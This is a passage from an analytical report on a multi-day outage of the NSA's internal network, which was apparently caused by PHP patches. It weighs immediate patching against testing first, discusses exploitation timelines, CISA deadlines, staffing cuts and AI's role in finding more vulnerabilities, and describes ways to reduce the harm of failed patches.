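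Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence only on 3 August, now held three posts, counting the AI task force. This could help him get information from different parts of the government quickly. But it also made an independent review less likely, because any inquiry by the cyber director's office would report to Clayton, who had already given an explanation for the outage.

On the same day, Clayton told CNN that Americans should expect more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service". He said much of the country's digital infrastructure was old and operators had to upgrade it for performance and security. *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026) quotes his example of a company that plans to shut down a system from 5 p.m. Saturday until 2 a.m. Sunday, but sometimes doesn't have it running again until 4 a.m. or Sunday afternoon because staff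 discover a problem while restarting it.

This fairly describes how maintenance goes wrong, but the example is mild compared with about three days of trouble on the agency's main internal network. Clayton also said that operators were taking down and restarting more systems than ever before. He gave no figures for the number of shutdowns or the share that overran, which would be the obvious way to test his explanation. Another big outage would not confirm it, because some outages would happen even if he were wrong.

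### The joint statement of 2 December

On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications secret and proves who sent them. They wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged government and industry to upgrade their infrastructure quickly.

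The discoveries concern the mathematics of encryption, whereas PHP2Shell was a problem with how a program handled memory. The agencies do not mention the outage, PHP or patching when they discuss the threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) does not connect the statement with the outage either. The statement is therefore not evidence about what happened to NSANet, even though it came from the NSA one day after Schumer's deadline.

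The public again had to accept an official conclusion without the details behind it. The agencies did not name the affected cryptography, and experts who knew more were bound to secrecy, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Eight technology companies endorsed the guidance, which gives it some support from outside the government, but several of them had an interest in the matter as AI developers.

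On the same day as the statement, the NSA separately told the operators of national security systems, which include NSANet, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers, and to find and remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve. Logins, connections and software updates all use encryption, so technicians will have to change many of the components that a network needs to work. An executive order that Trump signed in June gives agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

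## What it means that patching disrupted the NSA itself

According to the official account, the NSA told the whole US government to patch PHP immediately, and then PHP patches took down much of the NSA's own internal network. Doubts remain about the cause, but others have backed this account. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Warner's team linked the outage to botched patches. It also cites a Washington Sun report that the NSA and bank executives had told Congress that patches prompted by AI were behind the disruptions. If this account is right, the NSA faced the same problem as every network operator, since installing a patch and delaying it can both do harm.

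### Patching at once or testing first

An operator can install a new patch immediately and risk an outage, or test it first and leave the flaw open for longer. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for NSANet. Suppose that two weeks of testing lowers the chance that a patch causes an outage from 5% to 1%, and that a break-in does 50 times as much harm as an outage. Testing then prevents an average of 0.04 outages per patch. The expected harm from waiting depends on the daily chance of a break-in through the flaw.

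| Daily chance of a break-in | Chance over two weeks | Average cost of waiting, in outages | Average saving from testing, in outages | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 6.6 | 0.04 | Patch at once |
| 0.01% | 0.14% | 0.07 | 0.04 | Patch at once |
| 0.002% | 0.028% | 0.014 | 0.04 | Test first |

At a daily chance of 1%, waiting to test a patch causes about 160 times as much expected harm as it prevents. At 0.002%, it prevents almost three times as much as it causes. The two are equal at about 0.006% a day, or roughly 2% over a year.

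A short test can be better than patching immediately or waiting the full two weeks. Suppose three days of testing finds most of the problems and lowers the chance of an outage to 2%. If the daily chance of a break-in is 0.01%, the three-day delay adds a break-in risk equivalent to 0.015 outages but prevents an expected 0.03 outages. Waiting the full two weeks adds more risk than it removes. Operators can also reduce the risk of a break-in while they test, for example by blocking suspicious requests.

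### Why NSANet is a hard case

A public web server running PHP in late October was probably closer to the 1% case than to the others. Attackers were making millions of attempts within a day of the patch, and DiMolfetta reported that a hacked site could also endanger its visitors, which makes a break-in more harmful. NSANet has no public visitors, and an attacker on the internet cannot try the flaw on it directly, so at first sight it belongs in the bottom row, where testing first is better.

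Insiders could change that. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone on the network works for a foreign intelligence service, and a 5% chance that such a person would use this flaw within two weeks. The combined chance is 0.5%, or about 0.036% a day, which is six times the break-even point, so the agency should patch at once. But a spy with broad access may not need a software flaw at all, and Snowden mostly didn't. If the chance of using the flaw is only 0.5%, testing first is better again. The right choice therefore depends on a probability that outsiders cannot know and the NSA can only guess.

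Skilled states also raise the estimate. They choose their targets, so the average rate of attacks across the internet is a poor guide to what they will do. A state that had already planted software on one NSANet computer could use a new PHP flaw to reach others, and would have strong reason to do so before the patch arrived. A state that had found the flaw on its own before October would gain less from a two-week delay, because it would already have had time to use it.

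The assumed harm from a break-in matters just as much. At a 0.002% daily chance of a break-in, testing first is better only if a break-in would do less than about 140 times as much harm as an outage. A three-day outage takes up a lot of the NSA's working time, but a spy who could read its databases for years might do thousands of times more harm. Two weeks of testing is usually sensible for an ordinary closed network, such as one that runs a factory's internal directory, but the case for patching NSANet within days is much stronger than its isolation suggests.

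The agency was apparently still patching 27 days after the release. If a break-in does as much harm as 50 outages and has a 0.002% chance of happening each day, the expected harm from the delay equals 0.027 outages, less than the 0.04 that testing prevents. The delay was therefore defensible on the most favorable assumptions, provided the staff spent it testing. It was too long under a higher estimate of the harm or a more realistic allowance for insiders.

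### How soon attackers use new flaws

Published figures on the speed of attacks differ widely. CrowdSec, a security company that collects attack reports from its users' servers, covered 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026 in *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026). Attackers used 36% of these flaws within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a similar share from the security firm Rapid7.

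*The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a median of 242 days between publication and confirmed exploitation for 1,732 flaws that CISA lists as known to have been exploited. Exploitation was confirmed within a week for only a quarter of them, and after more than a year for 45%. According to *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the security firm VulnCheck found a median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026.

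CrowdSec records the first attack that its own users' servers detect, while Heaton relies on CISA's catalog, which includes many old flaws and may list one long after the first attack. CrowdSec's figures are therefore more useful for deciding how long to test a new patch. Heaton's show that old flaws stay dangerous, so an operator who never installs a patch usually takes a bigger risk than one who tests it for two weeks first.

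These figures also leave out flaws not known to have been exploited, which are the great majority. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by mid-November, 1,363 (1.4%) were known to have been exploited, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). That share will rise as attackers exploit more of them. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similar share in July for flaws that AI had found. If 63% of exploited flaws are attacked within a week, as in CrowdSec's data, fewer than one in a hundred new flaws is attacked that soon. Most patches can therefore wait for proper tests, but an operator has to recognize the few that cannot.

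PHP2Shell was one of those few, although successful attacks took longer to appear than many people had feared. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reported that experts played down the danger of mass attacks during the first days because working attack code was scarce. Two security firms, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, claimed to have seen successful attacks but later withdrew the claims. By Sunday, 25 October, several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws, and by 27 October CISA and security researchers had confirmed successful attacks (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). In hindsight, many operators could have spent two or three days testing, but they could not have known that on 21 October.

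### How often patches fail

There is much less evidence on failed patches. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all installed patches, including those that caused no trouble, and few organizations publish one. The 5% and 1% used above are guesses, and real rates probably differ greatly between a small fix to one program and a change to something that thousands of programs rely on.

Two experts who spoke to reporters in November agreed on why failures might be getting more common. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company A Security sells automated attack testing, told Reuters in a story republished by The Straits Times that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff have too many updates to test each one. These are informed opinions, but neither expert gave a failure rate,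 and people who sell security services have a reason to stress the danger.

A patch can also fail to close the vulnerability, as the October fix for PHP2Shell did. Each such fix is another change that could break something.

### The effect of volume

A team that tests as carefully as before can still have more outages because it has more changes to install. If each change has a 1% chance of causing an outage, and failures are independent, ten changes have about a 10% chance of causing at least one. With 60 changes the chance is about 45%, and with 120 it is about 70%. To keep the overall risk at 10% with 60 changes, an operator would have to lower the failure rate of each to about 0.18%.

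The number of known flaws has grown. Lichtenberg cites a count of 89,849 vulnerabilities published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. October had 17,049, nearly four times as many as October 2025. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) gives about 1,093 for Microsoft's main monthly release and describes October's release as larger.

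AI is the most likely explanation for such sudden growth, but how much of the growth comes from AI is harder to establish. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to people hunting for flaws with AI. However, the public records do not show how anyone found a flaw, and IBM, which counted a 578% jump in disclosures across four major sources, wrote that its data did not prove a causal link.

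The number of risky changes has also grown less than the number of flaws. Microsoft packs many fixes into one update, so patching 1,200 flaws does not create 1,200 separate chances of an outage. According to a count Lichtenberg cites, the number of flaws that need urgent patching has hardly grown, so an operator who patched only those would not have much more emergency work than in 2025. The extra work falls on operators who try to install everything quickly or who cannot tell which flaws are urgent.

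Combining patches makes failures harder to trace. If technicians install 60 fixes in one night and a server then fails, any of the 60 could be the cause. If they installed one fix per night, they would know immediately which to remove, but the last flaw would stay unpatched for two months. The NSA may have faced this trade-off, since DiMolfetta's sources described a series of software upgrades.

### Federal deadlines

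Civilian agencies now have little freedom to make this choice themselves. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive that sets deadlines by risk, partly because AI gives attackers a head start. The deadline for each flaw depends on whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether a successful attacker gains total or partial control. Tenable, which sells tools for finding flaws, summarizes the deadlines in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

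| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a search for signs of a break-in | Attackers already exploit the flaw, and it gives total control |
| 3 days | No known attacks yet, but the system is exposed, the attack can be automated and it gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws that attackers already exploit |
| 60 days | Some lower-risk cases, such as an internal system where an automated attack gives partial control |
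| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

When CISA tried this scheme at one large agency, only 1% of the cases fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The directive therefore reduces the number of hurried changes and speeds up the most important ones.

Legal and technical summaries disagree about whether an internal system can fall under the three-day deadline. Tenable says it can if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the flaw gives them total control. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* says that an attacker must also be able to automate the attack. Wiley calls three days "extremely aggressive", and notes that agencies with severe difficulty installing a patch can contact CISA.

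A three-day deadline leaves little time for testing. CISA's guidance tells agencies to collect evidence of a possible break-in and then apply critical patches within 24 hours of a flaw joining its list, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. But *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that an agency can also meet the deadline by disabling the vulnerable system or removing it from the internet. A cautious operator can therefore test a patch without leaving the flaw exposed, as long as people can do without the system for a while.

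CISA added the PHP flaws to its list on the evening of Monday, 26 October, and gave civilian agencies until Thursday to patch them. NSANet was exempt because such directives do not apply to national security systems (CISA, *BOD 26-04*, 2026). If the NSA installed the patches only on 17 November, it did so 19 days after the three-day deadline for civilian agencies. Under a 14-day deadline counted from the same Monday, it would have been 8 days late.

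National security systems have their own rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued in June, requires them to match or exceed the standards that a 2025 executive order set for other federal systems. That order predates CISA's new deadlines by a year. The Committee on National Security Systems can issue binding directives to the owners of these networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The NSA's director is the national manager for these systems, so the agency helps oversee the rules that NSANet must follow. The committee may have set a deadline for PHP, but none is publicly known.

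Many organizations are slower than the NSA appears to have been. Tenable cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. The comparison with the NSA's 27 days is rough, because it isn't publicly known when the agency started or finished.

### Competence and chance

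An agency that advises others on patching should be better at it than most, but expertise does not prevent every failed change. In July 2024, a faulty update to the security company CrowdStrike's own software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Experts also tend to run larger and more complicated systems, which have more ways to fail.

A single outage is weak evidence of carelessness. If a careful agency's changes fail 1% of the time and a careless agency's fail 5% of the time, then after 60 changes the careful agency has a 45% chance of at least one outage and the careless one has a 95% chance. Someone who thought the NSA was equally likely to be either kind of agency, and then learned of an outage, should raise the probability that it is careless from 50% to only about 68%.

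The length of the outage is more damaging to the agency than the fact that it happened. Any operator can install a bad patch, but a well-prepared one should usually be able to remove it within hours. NSANet had trouble for about three days, and the NSA has not explained why.

One poorly documented event cannot settle broader questions about patching either. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many patches the agency installed without trouble in 2026, so the outage gives no failure rate. Determining whether patching has become riskier since AI began to find so many flaws would require a comparison with earlier years. The outage also does not show that the NSA should have left PHP unpatched, since a break-in that the patches prevented would leave no trace in the public record.

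### Old systems and staff cuts

Clayton has put much of the blame on old technology. He told Congress that computer systems are advancing so quickly that older equipment is becoming outdated much sooner, The Straits Times reported. John Cosgrove, who runs a security advisory firm, similarly said that banks had cut costs and let technical problems build up, which might not have mattered until AI increased the pace of change.

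NSANet's older parts, whatever they are, had presumably been running for years, and old systems often work well enough until someone changes them. Their age can explain why a patch did more damage than expected, but the patch explains why the damage came that week. Replacing the old systems would also require a long series of large changes, each of which can fail, as the FAA found when its contractor was modernizing its network. Replacement is probably still worthwhile because newer systems are easier to patch and restore, but the benefits would come only after a period of higher risk.

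Cuts at the NSA are another possible cause. In April 2025 President Trump dismissed the agency's director, General Timothy Haugh. The civilian deputy director, Wendy Noble, also lost her post that month. Lieutenant General William Hartman led the agency as acting director for the rest of the year. The NSA also set out in 2025 to shed up to 2,000 civilian employees. Experienced administrators are often the only people who remember why an old server has an unusual setting. If they leave, the remaining staff may install a patch without knowing that it will break that setting.

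The staffing explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that the people who left included those who maintained NSANet or PHP. The agency may have protected those jobs. Some of its problems are also older than the cuts. For example, the outside accountants rated its security program poorly as of 31 May 2025, less than two months after Haugh's dismissal. After the 2000 failure, the agency's staff also blamed a lack of resources, while industry experts blamed management. The staffing explanation would be much stronger if an inquiry found that a particular unfilled job had delayed the tests or the repair.

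### Whether the outage showed resilience

A more favorable reading is that the NSA lost an important network for three days, but its backups kept its most urgent work going. The disruption also reached the agency's site in Georgia, where intelligence work focuses on the Middle East. Two unnamed sources told Matishak that the trouble there had not harmed intelligence operations, and that the outages had not limited the NSA's support for Trump's trip to Asia.

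But the backups did more to keep the mission going than to keep employees working. The agency sent most employees home, and some facilities still had delayed openings on Friday, when the network was largely back. The outage came in a week without a major military crisis, as far as the public knows. A backup that can support a presidential trip might not be able to replace NSANet in a war, when thousands more analysts would need it at once. The NSA could learn a lot by measuring which work stopped and for how long, although it would probably keep the results secret.

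Steinhauer offered Forlini a different defense of the disruption, comparing patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is a nuisance but much better than letting the bridge collapse. The comparison is fair to patching in general but less helpful for judging the NSA, because a road agency announces a closure in advance and the NSA had not planned to close its headquarters. Steinhauer also expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems, but that decline is uncertain because programmers keep writing new software with new flaws.

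### Organizations with fewer resources

Few organizations can assign as many people to patching as a large bank can. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws found with Anthropic's Mythos model, Forlini reported. A town government or a medical practice may have one part-time technician, who cannot build a copy of the network and test every patch on it.

That technician should still not conclude from the NSA's trouble that patching is too dangerous. Small organizations often have web servers on the open internet, where attack is far more likely than on NSANet. Their systems are usually simpler too, so a bad patch is easier to find and remove. For an exposed server with a severe flaw, the best course is usually to back it up, install the patch the same day and accept that the patch might fail. Many small organizations would do better to rent software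 from a provider that installs the patches. They would then depend on that provider, whose mistakes can affect thousands of customers at once, as Microsoft's did on 12 November.

They also need to know which flaws matter, and official lists do not always help. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes an attack on OpenEMR, free medical records software that an estimated 100,000 providers use. VulnCheck set up vulnerable copies as bait. Attackers began exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours after the flaws were added to the public catalog on 8 November. They stole database passwords and installed hidden ways to return. As of 4 December, CISA's list contained none of OpenEMR's flaws, so a clinic that patched only what CISA listed would have left them all open.

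The NSA's experience is more instructive for organizations that cannot tolerate an outage, such as a small hospital or a water company. For them a break-in may do only a few times as much harm as an outage, because both can stop them from treating patients or supplying water. If a break-in does 5 times as much harm as an outage instead of 50, the break-even chance of attack in the earlier calculation rises tenfold, to about 0.06% a day. Such an organization has more reason to test patches before installing them, and to keep paper records or manual controls for outages.

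### Making failed patches less harmful

A staged rollout limits how many users a bad patch can affect. Technicians install the patch on a few machines and watch them before moving on to larger groups, which Microsoft's customers call rings. With 1,000 servers, they might patch 10 on the first day, 100 on the third, and the rest a week after they began. If the patch crashes the first 10, the other 990 are still running. myITforum recommends tightening these rings now that there are so many patches, and isolating vulnerable systems when staff cannot patch fast enough.

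Patching a small group of machines first and watching them for a week works poorly for faults that appear only under heavy load. Microsoft's faulty fix ran for more than three months before it failed, so a week of watching would not have caught it. Some systems also have no small group to start with. If everyone on a network logs in through the same two servers, patching one of them puts half the login capacity at risk.

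Practicing how to undo a patch may be the most valuable remedy, because it changes the choice between patching at once and testing first. Suppose technicians can restore the old version in 3 hours instead of 3 days. If harm is proportional to time, an outage then does one twenty-fourth as much harm, and a break-in that used to be as harmful as 50 outages is as harmful as 1,200. If the daily chance of a break-in is 0.002%, patching at once is then better than testing for two weeks. An agency that can recover quickly can therefore patch quickly without having to choose between security and a working network.

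The practice has to be realistic and include restoring backups, because an untested backup may be incomplete. Technicians also need a rule for when to give up on a repair and return to the previous version, because it is tempting to keep trying. NIST, the federal standards institute, includes checking that patches were installed properly in its definition of patch management, but its guide is not written for national security systems.

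A separate login system would help technicians and essential staff when the main one fails or cannot keep up. It should not share software with the main system, since the same bad patch could otherwise break both, and technicians should patch the two on different days. A second system would also give attackers another way in, and someone would have to guard and maintain it even though few people use it. Logins slowed NSANet's recovery, so spare login capacity would have let people back in sooner.

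AI could also help with the testing. Jeff Collins, who heads the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds flaws at machine speed while testing remains at human speed. A model could read a patch, list the programs that depend on the code it changes, write tests for each, and run them overnight on a copy of the network. Three days of testing might then find as many problems as two weeks does now, which would make it worthwhile to test even fairly urgent patches before installing them.

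There is little public evidence yet on how much this would reduce outages. The tests could miss any problem that the copy doesn't reproduce, and building a faithful copy of a large classified network, with its old programs and peak traffic, may be harder than writing the tests. The NSA would have to run the model inside its own secure systems. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, warned that an AI which finds a flaw "may not know what else breaks when you fix it", and that the person approving the patch may not know either. If one model wrote the patch and a different one tested it, they would be less likely to miss the same problem. A technician would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking that night.
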